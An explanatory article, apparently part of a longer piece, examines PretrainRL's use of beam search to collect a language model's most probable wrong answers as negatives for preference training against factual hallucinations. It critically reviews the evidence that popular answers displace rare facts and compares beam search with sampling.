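# Beam search as a source of negative examples in preference training against hallucinations

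## Wrong answers that a language model finds likely

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. This process doesn't check whether the answer is true. If the most probable continuation is false, the model outputs it anyway, usually in the same fluent tone as a true answer. Researchers call a checkable but false statement by a language model a factual hallucination.

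To reduce hallucinations, *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, February 2026) proposes using beam search to list a model's most probable answers to a question. The method then removes the correct answer from the list and trains the model to prefer it to the wrong answers that remain.

### How often models still state falsehoods

Language models give false answers much less often than they did a year ago, at least on hard questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics. The test was closed-book, so the models had no search tools or documents and relied on what they had learned in training. The score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The best model of late 2025 scored 4.8. Only three models scored above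 zero, so the others gave at least as many false answers as true ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a harder version of the test that leaves out questions frontier models found easy. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), leads with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The difference means that it gave false answers to about 12% of the questions. This overstates its error rate on everyday questions, which include easier ones.

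The remaining 9% or so were partial answers and refusals. So when Fable 5.2 failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The same ratio for two of Google's Gemini 4 models is about 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. A developer can lower the number of falsehoods simply by getting a model to abstain more, though it will lose some correct answers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous Claude release reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with almost no change in the net score.

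If hallucination is guessing, abstention is the obvious remedy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it is, and that training and evaluation both reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues object that a model which has learned to say "I don't know" still lacks the right answer, and that abstention only conceals the problem. That seems a bit harsh, since anyone about to act on an answer is better off with silence than with a confident error, but abstention can't supply the missing fact. Knowledge editing can, by altering the parameters associated with that fact, though a large number of edits tends to damage the model's other abilities. The beam search method tries to elicit the right facts at scale by changing which answer the model ranks first.

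### The probability of an answer

To see what "ranks first" means, take an invented painter, Ilse Marrant, born in Ghent. Someone asks a model where Marrant was born. Suppose the model splits "Ghent" into two tokens, "G" and "hent", and then has to emit a marker that ends the answer. It assigns a probability to each token given the question and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

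P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × … × P(end | question, all tokens)

If "G" has probability 0.10, "hent" after "G" has 0.92 and the end marker has 0.98, then "Ghent" has a probability of 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.98, or about 0.09. If "Paris" is a single token with probability 0.39, followed by the same end marker, then "Paris" has a probability of about 0.38. Software that always takes the most probable token will print "Paris", while software that samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will print "Paris" in about 38 runs out of 100 and "Ghent" in about nine.

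The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because these are below one, long answers become very improbable, so people usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The standard way of computing token probabilities never gives any token exactly zero, so every possible answer has some probability, including the true one and nonsense.

A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France) or, here, (Ilse Marrant, born in, Ghent). The first two parts make a question and the third is its answer, so we can measure how well a model knows a fact by the probability it gives the object after the subject and relation. Head knowledge means the facts and answers that are very frequent in the training text, such as Paris as a painter's birthplace, and tail knowledge means the rare ones, such as Marrant's birth in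 Ghent. A model that has read far more about painters born in Paris tends to give Paris as Marrant's birthplace too. A base model has only learned to predict the next token from a huge body of text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests and holding a conversation, as every commercial chatbot has.

### Three cases

The same wrong answer, "Paris", can come from very different distributions. Here are three that a model might have for the Marrant question, with the remaining probability spread over other answers.

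| Answer | Truth ranked first | Truth outranked | Truth almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent (true) | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| Paris | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Brussels | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vienna | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The model ranks the true answer as most probable, so there is little to correct. Random sampling would still produce a false answer about half the time.

The method is meant for cases where a false answer outranks the correct one, because lowering the false answers can be enough to put the correct one first. If training pushed Paris and Brussels down to 0.08 each, Ghent would lead with the 0.09 it already has, unless the 0.39 taken from the two cities went to another false answer. That could happen, because lowering the probability of Paris and Brussels doesn't ensure that the freed probability goes to Ghent.

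When a model gives the correct answer a very low probability, lowering the probability of wrong answers does almost nothing to help. If the correct answer is Ghent and training suppresses Paris, Brussels becomes the most likely answer, and if training suppresses Brussels too, Vienna does. Ghent would have to become about a hundred thousand times more likely to compete, which would mean teaching the model a new fact rather than reordering the answers it already finds likely.

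The baseline measurements in *PretrainRL* allow a rough estimate of how many real questions fall into each group. Before doing any training of their own, Liu and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy and its hit ratio, the share of questions for which at least one of 50 answers from beam search was correct. The hit ratio minus the accuracy approximates the share of questions for which the 50 answers include a correct one but the model ranks a wrong answer above it. The models are base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, and the number after each name is the model's parameter count in billions. The questions come from three public collections that all lean towards obscure facts.

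| Questions | Model | Truth ranked first | Truth lower in the list | Truth not among the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 13% | 19% | 68% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-14B | 19% | 22% | 58% |
| PopQA | Llama3-8B | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| EntityQuestions | Qwen3-4B | 16% | 28% | 55% |
| Wikidata set | Qwen3-4B | 21% | 46% | 33% |
| Wikidata set | Llama3-8B | 28% | 47% | 26% |

The split is only approximate. One comparison method in the paper has an accuracy slightly higher than its hit ratio, which would be impossible if both came from the same list. Still, the differences between the collections are large. On the Wikidata questions, perfect reordering would raise Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 21% to about 67%. On PopQA, it would reach only about 32%, because the correct answer is missing from the list for two questions in three.

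Even those ceilings are probably too high, because a correct answer's place among the 50 can be very weak evidence that the model knows it. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", Liu and colleagues found the correct answer, Yungay Province, in 29th place with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as a sign that the model retains a latent memory of the fact. But if the answer is four tokens long, that probability averages roughly one in a hundred million per token. "Yungay Province" also repeats the name in the question, so a model could produce it without having stored anything about Yungay. The example looks much more like the case in the Marrant table where the correct answer is almost absent than the one where it is outranked. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and a cutoff of 50 answers is a fairly arbitrary way to separate them.

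### The method in five steps

Suppose the model is in the middle column of the Marrant table, with Paris first and Ghent third. The method then runs as follows.

1. **Ask.** A script turns the subject and the relation of a triple into a prompt and leaves out the object: where was Ilse Marrant born?
2. **List the answers.** Beam search keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step and returns a ranked list of full ones, each with its probability. Here the list begins Paris, Brussels, Ghent, Vienna.
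3. **Remove the truth.** The script deletes Ghent. It should also delete other correct forms, such as the Dutch spelling "Gent", since any that stay behind become false negatives, correct answers that the training treats as wrong.
4. **Form pairs.** Each wrong answer near the top of the list becomes a negative, an answer that the model will learn to make less likely. A preference pair joins the question to the true answer and one negative: Ghent over Paris, Ghent over Brussels.
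5. **Train.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap in log probability between the preferred answer and the negative, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Alongside it runs a likelihood term, which is ordinary next-token training on the true answer.

This method differs from other preference training in the source of its negatives. A person writing wrong answers for the Marrant question might offer Tokyo, but the model already gives Tokyo a very low probability, so training against it would change almost nothing. Beam search finds the wrong answers that the model is likely to give instead of the correct one. It also saves the developer from counting how often each fact occurs in the training text, which is laborious and requires access to text that most people don't have.

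Liu and colleagues call their principle "debiasing then learning", which means lowering the probability of false answers to make room for the true one, then raising the probability of the true one. The order is conceptual, since the two losses are added together and act at the same time. The method also trains on every triple without first sorting questions by case, and the likelihood term raises the probability of the true answer whether the model ranked it third or not at all. Some of the method's effect may therefore come from teaching the model new facts, which ordinary training can do without negative examples.

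An important difference from the five steps is that the researchers drew negatives from a pool shared by all questions of the same type, instead of keeping a separate list for each question. They gathered the answers that the model favoured across each type, kept the 20 most frequent, and drew five at random for each question. The negatives for Marrant would then be popular birthplaces in general, which might not include Brussels.

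Despite its name, *PretrainRL* applies its method in a further round of training on finished base models, rather than training a model from scratch. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, chose base models because they believe instruction tuning makes a model's knowledge harder to change.

Liu and colleagues, who developed the method, ran the only full test of it. They published the results in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, the companion volume to a leading conference on language processing. They tested four base models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on the three question collections above. In every comparison, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, which included DPO alone and next-token training alone. The training pairs come from the same collections as the test questions, and the largest of the four models is small compared with systems such as Fable 5.2.

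## Why popular answers displace rare ones

Liu and colleagues base the beam search method on the assumption that likely wrong answers are head knowledge, like Paris in the case of Ilse Marrant. They infer this from a short argument about how language models learn, and don't check it by counting how often the wrong answers occur in the training text. They then treat any wrong answer a model is likely to give as head knowledge.

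### The two-triple argument

The argument uses two (subject, relation, object) triples that share only the relation. One occurs hundreds of times as often as the other in the training text. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting each object in proportion to how often that fact appears, so nearly all of the reward comes from the frequent fact. Liu and colleagues claim that the model therefore learns P(object | relation), the probability of an object given only the relation, instead of P(object | subject, relation), which also depends on the subject. The popular object then gets a high probability even when the question is about the rare subject. They also claim that the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts, becomes concentrated on the relation and gives too little weight to the subject, though none of their experiments measures attention.

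Their example is a training text in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about Brand A and one about Brand B, and the model can't see the brand at all. It has to give red the same probability, q, after both brands, which leaves 1 − q for blue. Training minimises the log loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words:

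Loss = −1000 × ln(q) − ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q is 1000/1001, or about 0.999. For Brand B, this model would give the wrong colour a probability of 99.9% and the right one 0.1%.

But real models receive the brand as input, so they can give red a probability of 1 after Brand A and blue a probability of 1 after Brand B. This brings the total loss to zero, compared with a minimum of about 7.9 for a model that ignores the brand. Next-token training therefore favours learning both facts, however lopsided their frequencies, and the imbalance alone doesn't explain why the popular answer displaces the rare one. The argument must also assume either that the model lacks the capacity to store the rare fact or that training ends before the model has learned it.

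Both are plausible because learning the rare fact reduces the loss so little. A model that gives each colour a probability of one half has a total loss of about 694 on the 1,001 sentences. Learning that shoes are usually red removes almost 99% of that loss without using the brand. Learning to use the brand would remove only the last 1%, and it competes with everything else the model could learn from trillions of words.

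Liu and colleagues also overstate how much a model gains by neglecting rare facts. Their formula for what training maximises adds up the probabilities of the two objects, weighted by frequency, but the loss they define earlier, which models actually train on, adds up the logarithms. This changes how much probability a model should give up on the common fact to learn the rare one. Suppose it could raise the probability of blue for Brand B from 0.001 to 0.5. With a plain sum, that would justify a drop of only 0.0005 in the probability of red for Brand A. With logarithms, it would justify a drop of about 0.006, twelve times as much, because the log loss heavily penalises a near-zero probability for a true answer. This doesn't refute the argument, since a model with enough capacity and training gets both facts right under either formula, but real training discourages the neglect of rare facts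 more than their formula suggests.

It's also doubtful that models lose a rare answer they once knew. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) describes a tiny model learning facts about 16 subjects and four relations. At first it spread its probability over every possible answer. It then reached a plateau where it gave only answers that fitted the relation, regardless of the subject, and it learned which answer went with which subject only after that. A second small model went through a similar phase, which the researchers call a "hallucination" stage. If large models learn in the same order, one that puts Marrant's birth in Paris may never have learned to answer Ghent. The eight answers to each relation were equally likely, so none was popular, but with unequal frequencies the plateau would presumably favour the common ones. This fits the argument that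 training ends too early. It gives less support to the idea that the model has already stored the truth and would produce it if the false answers were suppressed.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A better test of the argument is to train models on text with known frequencies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, using artificial text of randomly chosen tokens so that no model could rely on what it had learned earlier. Each training sequence had a part shared with other sequences, which represents the relation, a distinct part, which represents the subject, and an answer. Within each group of sequences, one answer was more common than the other by a ratio of between 2:1 and 100:1, with 100 groups for each ratio.

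The researchers then gave the models the prompts whose correct answer was the rare one and recorded how often they produced the popular answer instead. They divided this by how often the models gave the popular answer where it was correct. The resulting error rate, R, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, P:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they lengthened the shared part of the prompt relative to the distinct part. They also fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, and the law they had fitted to artificial text predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%. In one of these tasks,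 five different events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to place the Istanbul event in Dubai.

This is good evidence that popular answers can displace rare ones even when every sentence in the training text is true, but it doesn't quite match the shoe example. The tested ratios stop at 100:1, and an error rate can't rise with the logarithm forever, so the law gives no reliable figure for 1,000:1. The bigger difference is that the shoe example repeats one fact about one brand, whereas in the artificial text and most of the English tasks, the popular answer belonged to many different subjects. Repeated sentences about Brand A aren't evidence about Brand B. But if a thousand brands had red shoes, that would be decent evidence that the next brand's shoes are red too, and a person who knew nothing else would make the same guess. Similarly, Paris is a common answer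 for birthplaces because many different people come from there.

The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with the two-triple argument. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones showed more overshadowing. If models dropped rare facts for lack of capacity, the larger ones should have done better. Capacity was probably sufficient even in the smaller models, because the artificial dataset had only 11,800 sequences. Stopping training too early is also an unlikely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues trained each model until it converged. They explain that larger models compress the text more efficiently and generalise more strongly from common patterns, and so handle exceptions less well.

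That may be right for small artificial datasets, but it doesn't show that larger models know fewer rare facts. In Liu and colleagues' baseline measurements, Qwen3-14B answered more of the obscure PopQA questions than Qwen3-4B did. The size comparison in the overshadowing study also mixes several model families, which differ in more than size.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in real training text. They asked OLMo, a language model whose training text is public, questions with two conditions. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. The training text had 11,365 mentions on the affirmative side of that question and 7,265 on the negative side, a ratio of less than 2:1. The researchers report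 five such cases, which show that a trained model can drop the less common condition. Five striking examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### How popular the wrong answers are

A model that relied only on P(object | relation) would ignore the subject and give the same birthplace for everyone, at least if it always output the most probable answer. Nearly all of its wrong answers would be more popular than the correct ones.

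Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place. For ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5), about 40 to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, depending on the type of question. For the five open models, the share was between 44% and 64% for films and songs, and between 69% and 79% for birthplaces.

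These figures are less impressive than they may seem. If a model picked each wrong director by taking the director of another film chosen at random from the collection, about half of its wrong answers would still be more popular than the correct ones. The shares for films and songs are close to half. Only those for birthplaces are clearly higher, and even they are not close to 100%.

ChatGPT's errors also look very different from one relation to another.

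| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong answers | 828 | 436 | 8,667 |
| Median popularity of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Median popularity of the true answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Share of distinct answers among the wrong ones | 0.787 | 0.821 | 0.133 |

The birthplace errors fit the premise well. ChatGPT gave only about 1,150 different places across its 8,667 errors, or each place seven to eight times on average, and the typical wrong place was much better known than the right one. Still, 1,150 is far more than the single place a model would give if it ignored the subject.

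ChatGPT's errors about film directors don't fit the idea that popular answers displace rare ones. It gave about 650 different names in 828 errors, and the typical wrong director was much more obscure than the true one.

Some of this contrast comes from the data and from how popularity is scored. The share of distinct answers tends to fall as the number of answers grows, and there are ten times as many wrong birthplaces as wrong directors. Many players also come from the same city, whereas few directors made a large share of the films on the list, so birthplaces would repeat more often even if every answer were correct. Ni and colleagues also assign zero popularity to any name they can't find in the Wikidata database, so an invented director counts as extremely obscure, and so does a famous one whose name is spelled unusually.

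How much the model has learned about a subject probably matters too. ChatGPT got more than 90% of the films right, so its errors were concentrated on the hardest ones. The much weaker Qwen2-7B got most films wrong, and 64% of the wrong directors it named were more popular than the correct ones. A model may default to popular answers when it has learned little about a subject, which is how Ni and colleagues interpret the results for birthplaces.

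A wrong answer can also be likely because it is associated with the subject. Liu and colleagues open their paper with a model that names Rome as the capital of Arno, a department of Napoleon's empire named after the Italian river. The correct answer is Florence. A model that ignored the subject would have no particular reason to choose the Italian capital over other popular ones, such as Paris and London.

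Ni and colleagues measured association by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. Between 20% and 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers appeared alongside the subject more often than the true answer did. A model might, for example, name a film's producer as its director. For the open models, the share was 5 to 10% on films and 33 to 47% on birthplaces. Such errors depend on the subject, so P(object | relation) can't account for them.

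The beam search method targets the most probable wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether models give more popular ones a higher probability. Ni and colleagues measured the correlation between a wrong answer's popularity and the model's confidence in it, holding constant the subject's popularity and its association with the answer. On films, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.31 for the open models but slightly negative for ChatGPT. On birthplaces, it was close to zero for all three models they analysed, perhaps because nearly all of the wrong places were well known. ChatGPT's confidence correlated much more strongly with association, at 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs.

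The evidence above is all correlational. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) came closer to an experiment. They kept multiple-choice questions fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong options. In the baseline version, they picked three wrong options at random from a list of candidates. In the "popular trap" version, they picked the three most popular candidates, all better known than the right answer.

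If popularity attracts models to wrong answers, the trap should lower their accuracy. On one set of questions, it had little effect on three of four open models. Llama-3-8B went from 44.9% to 45.5%, Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0% to 42.0% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 31.2% to 31.1%. The fourth, Gemma-2-9b, improved from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names with little connection to the question may be easy to rule out. The trap did lower the accuracy of stronger models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4% and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%.

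The paper's main evidence is a strong negative correlation, −0.89 for one model, between choosing a popular option and being right. This is mostly an artefact. In the trap version every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so even a random error counts as choosing a more popular answer. The changes in accuracy are the better measure, and they suggest that popularity lowers accuracy by a few percentage points in some models and not at all in others. Popularity may matter more when the model has to produce the candidates itself instead of choosing from a printed list.

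### Other causes of false answers

Models can also hallucinate when no popular answer misleads them. Kalai and colleagues prove this for what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from patterns in the text. In their mathematical model, each correct answer is a random choice from the possible ones, so no answer is more popular than another.

The error rate depends instead on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Facts seen once serve as a gauge of how many the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The theorem gives a lower bound for the error rate of a base model:

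error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. For birthdays W is 364, so the second term is about 0.005, and with a billion training examples the third is also about 0.005. If 20% of the examples are singletons, a well calibrated base model will be wrong at least 19% of the time.

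Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. A model with no information about a person's birthday can spread its probability thinly over the whole calendar, so that no single wrong date displaces the correct one the way Paris displaces Ghent.

Liu and colleagues cite this work to support their view that the training objective causes hallucinations, and it does support that view. But they need both the correct answer to have a low probability and some wrong answer to have a high one. The theorem explains the correct answer's low probability by the rarity of the fact, and does not involve competition from popular answers.

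Some errors come from the training text itself. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories found in it. Such a falsehood may be very common in the text, but it is about the very subject of the question, so taking closer account of the subject wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues play down noisy data as a cause. Other errors come from limits of the model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it reads text as tokens rather than letters, while a related model that reasons step by step got it right. Kalai and colleagues also criticise the habit of grading guesses more generously than admissions of ignorance. This habit helps to explain why models answer at all when they are unsure, but it does little to explain which wrong answer they give.

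A model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat about the same triples in several wordings and studied cases where it answered one wording correctly and another incorrectly. It correctly completed a sentence about the expertise of Isaac Barrow, a seventeenth-century mathematician, but when asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was unclear. The fact was equally rare both times, and the competing answers were equally popular, so frequency alone can't explain why only one wording failed.

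Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of these errors by type and by the popularity of the subject, and found no significant link between the two. Around half of the errors named a wrong entity, and the rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text. The lack of a link is a weak argument against the premise, because they measured the popularity of the subject, such as Barrow, while the premise concerns the popularity of the wrong answer.

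The researchers read off which token each layer of the model would have produced if it had been the last. When the final answer was right, the correct token had ranked first in an earlier layer about 78% of the time, compared with 31% when the final answer was wrong. So in most failures the model seems not to have retrieved the fact. In some of the other failures, the correct token ranked first and later layers then suppressed it. These cases are the closest this evidence comes to showing a false answer displacing a fact the model knew.

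### Where the premise holds

The premise that popular answers displace rare ones works best for relations like birthplace, where many subjects share a modest number of answers, and for subjects the model knows little about. In those cases, the likely wrong answers are mostly the same well-known places. The premise works much less well for film directors, and birthdays may have no especially popular answer. Even where popular answers dominate, the models' errors vary too much from subject to subject for P(object | relation) to fully describe what they have learned. These limits matter mainly for the shared pool of negatives, because a separate beam search for each question finds the likely wrong answers regardless of why they are likely.

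The premise is about how often an object occurs with a relation, such as how often the training text gives Paris as someone's birthplace. But the studies of wrong answers use page views or Wikipedia editions, which measure general fame, and a famous city isn't necessarily a common birthplace. Researchers could test the premise directly on a model with public training text, such as OLMo, by counting the birthplaces in that text and checking whether the most common ones are also the wrong answers that beam search ranks highest.

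## How beam search lists the wrong answers

A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can produce more than 3 × 10¹⁵ different three-token answers to a question, far too many to score one by one. Beam search finds likely ones by building answers token by token and keeping only the k most probable partial answers at each step, where k is the beam width.

### The search step by step

1. **Start.** The model reads the question and computes a probability for every possible first token. The program keeps the k most probable.
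2. **Extend.** For each partial answer still in play, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. With a width of 4 and 150,000 tokens, this makes 600,000 longer partial answers.
3. **Score.** The program adds the log probability of the new token to that of the partial answer before it: log P(longer answer) = log P(partial answer) + log P(new token | question, partial answer).
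4. **Cut.** The program ranks all the extensions together and keeps the k best. One beginning can supply several of them and another none.
5. **Finish.** An answer is complete when the model adds the end marker. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has k complete answers or reaches a length limit, then returns the answers in order of probability.

Suppose someone asks a model who directed an obscure film, and the correct answer is an invented director, Maria Lind. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each first name and surname as one token and ignore the end marker. The model gives "Steven" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "James" 0.25 and "Maria" 0.10. Many other first tokens share the rest, each with less than 0.08. The four most probable full names are:

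| Answer | First token | Second token | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Spielberg | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| James Cameron | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Steven Soderbergh | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Maria Lind (true) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

How much of this list beam search returns depends on its width.

| Width | Kept after the first token | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steven, James | Spielberg, Cameron |
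| 3 | Steven, James, Maria | Spielberg, Cameron, Soderbergh |
| 4 | Steven, James, Maria and one other | Spielberg, Cameron, Soderbergh, Lind |

A search of width 2 drops Maria after the first token. A search of width 3 keeps Maria for one more step, but then three full names score higher than Maria Lind. At width 4, Maria Lind ranks fourth. The extra first token kept at this width can't displace that name, because the token's probability is below 0.08 and adding a surname can only lower it.

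Losing the true answer does no harm when the aim is to collect negatives, since the script would delete it anyway. But it affects measurements of what a model knows. Under the hit ratio that Liu and colleagues report, this question would be a miss at width 3 and a hit at width 4 for the same model.

Beam search can also lose the most probable answer. Suppose that twenty surnames were equally likely after Steven, and twenty after James. No full name beginning with Steven would have a probability above 0.02, and none beginning with James would exceed 0.0125. Maria Lind would be the most probable name, at 0.08, but a search of width 2 would already have dropped it. The search can also lose a likely falsehood that starts with an improbable token, so it's sensible to use a beam width larger than the number of negatives needed.

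### Greedy decoding and random sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which makes it a beam search of width 1. It takes the least compute to find a falsehood this way, but greedy decoding yields at most one per question, and none when the model answers correctly. It can also miss the most probable answer. If "Spielberg" had a probability of 0.5 after "Steven" instead of 0.6, the probability of the full name would drop to 0.20, below James Cameron at 0.225, but greedy decoding would still output Steven Spielberg.

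Random sampling can find several falsehoods, but it often repeats them. Ten samples from the film example would include all three famous directors only about 61% of the time, while beam search with a width of 3 finds them every time. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of samples or the beam width, so beam search needs about a third as much. It requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, but anyone able to train the model has them.

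Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues measured how often sampled answers repeat in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025). They drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. About 30 to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long, and about 17% did when answers were eight tokens or longer.

One study estimated how uncertain a model is by checking whether its alternative answers agree with the one it gave. Across six models, beam search candidates weighted by their probabilities generally gave better estimates than the same number of random samples. Three to five candidates gave most of the benefit, and the advantage became negligible once answers reached about seven tokens. Beam search has this advantage because it avoids duplicate answers, which also helps in the separate task of collecting negatives. Names, places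 and dates are mostly short enough to benefit.

Fadeeva and colleagues also worked out how much of the model's probability the list must cover. Random samples give an estimate with some chance error, which shrinks as their number, M, grows. Beam search has no chance error but ignores everything outside its list. If the listed answers have a total probability of m, beam search is sure to have the smaller expected squared error when

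m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

For ten answers, m must exceed about 0.84. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met this condition, though the share was 30 to 40% for answers of up to three tokens. The condition assumes the worst case, so beam search can do better without meeting it, and in the experiments it usually did. For negatives, it matters more that ten answers often leave out a sizeable part of what the model might say. The four names in the film example have a total probability of 0.665, which leaves about a third of the probability to unlisted answers. Each missing answer is usually less likely than those on the list, but together they can account for many errors.

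Beam search also tends to rank full names below short ones because they have more tokens. Many programs compensate by dividing an answer's log probability by its length. This can put a four-token answer with a probability of 0.02 above a one-token answer with a probability of 0.10, because the averages per token are −0.98 and −2.30. The adjustment may help when someone wants a complete sentence, but it's a poor way to find likely falsehoods, since the model would give the short answer five times as often. Liu and colleagues rank answers by the product of their token probabilities, without adjusting for length.

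### Near-duplicates and fragments

Beam search returns different strings, but several of them can give the same answer. For example, "Steven Spielberg", "Spielberg" and "Director Steven Spielberg" could take three of the four places in a list. Diverse beam search is meant to prevent this by dividing the beam into groups and penalising each group for tokens that earlier groups chose at the same step. In the film example, a second group would be less likely to start with Steven or James and more likely to reach Maria.

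The penalty in diverse beam search applies to tokens rather than meanings, so it treats "Ghent" and "Gent" as different answers and may favour the second spelling for being different. Fadeeva and colleagues tried eight settings of diverse beam search on 500-question subsets. It beat plain beam search in only two of 96 comparisons, both by less than 0.01 on their scale. They were again estimating uncertainty, so this doesn't rule out that diverse beam search produces better negatives. Still, running a wider plain search and merging the variants afterwards seems simpler, and it keeps the original probabilities.

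Beam search can also list fragments and non-answers, such as "Steven" or "the director". Constrained beam search avoids this by allowing only tokens that continue an entry on a fixed list, such as the names of all film directors in a database. The program stores the names as a trie, a tree in which names with the same beginning share a branch. But the search can't find a wrong answer that isn't in the database, such as a director the model has made up.

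The constraint doesn't stop beam search from dropping good candidates early either. *Lost in Decoding?* (Mekonnen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points this out for search engines that find documents by generating their identifiers. Many of these systems use a trie, but they can still drop the beginning of a relevant identifier before the rest of it can raise its score.

### A high place is not a high probability

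A beam search of width 50 is meant to return 50 answers, even if the model gives only two of them much probability. An answer's rank therefore shows how it compares with the others on the list, but not how often the model would give it.

In the Yungay example, the correct answer ranks 29th of 50, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. If that figure is accurate, someone sampling a billion answers a second would expect to wait more than 10¹⁵ years to see the correct answer. The 21 answers ranked below it are no more likely, so if a developer used all 49 wrong answers as negatives, over 40% of the training pairs would contain a wrong answer that the model practically never gives.

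The figure of 5.6 × 10⁻³³ is suspicious. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 5 × 10²⁰ answers of up to four tokens. If only 28 answers were more probable than 5.6 × 10⁻³³, all the other short answers together would have a probability below 3 × 10⁻¹². A small model is unlikely to give them so little probability when the question is about an obscure capital. One possible explanation is that the model kept generating text after the answer and the score included that text. A passage of 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.23 each would have about the same product. Liu and colleagues don't explain the number. Anyone repeating the procedure would need to score only the answer, because otherwise a probability threshold will reject likely answers because of the text that follows them.

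*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of hidden knowledge than the Yungay example. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when an answer it samples is correct, and then tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. For some test questions, none of the 128 answers sampled before training was correct. The trained models correctly answered 6 to 13% of these questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

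This supports the idea that models can hold facts they rarely express. But an answer with a probability of 1% still has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples. Yang and colleagues found that, with 256 samples, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had moved to the top. The untrained models would therefore probably produce most of those facts about once in every few hundred samples, which is little evidence about answers with a probability of 10⁻³³.

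A very low probability doesn't prove ignorance either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all of them were wrong. For 9% of the questions, a scoring method based on the model's internal state rated the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. This is good evidence that some knowledge stays hidden, but it comes from the model's internal state, not from the answer's rank in a beam search list.

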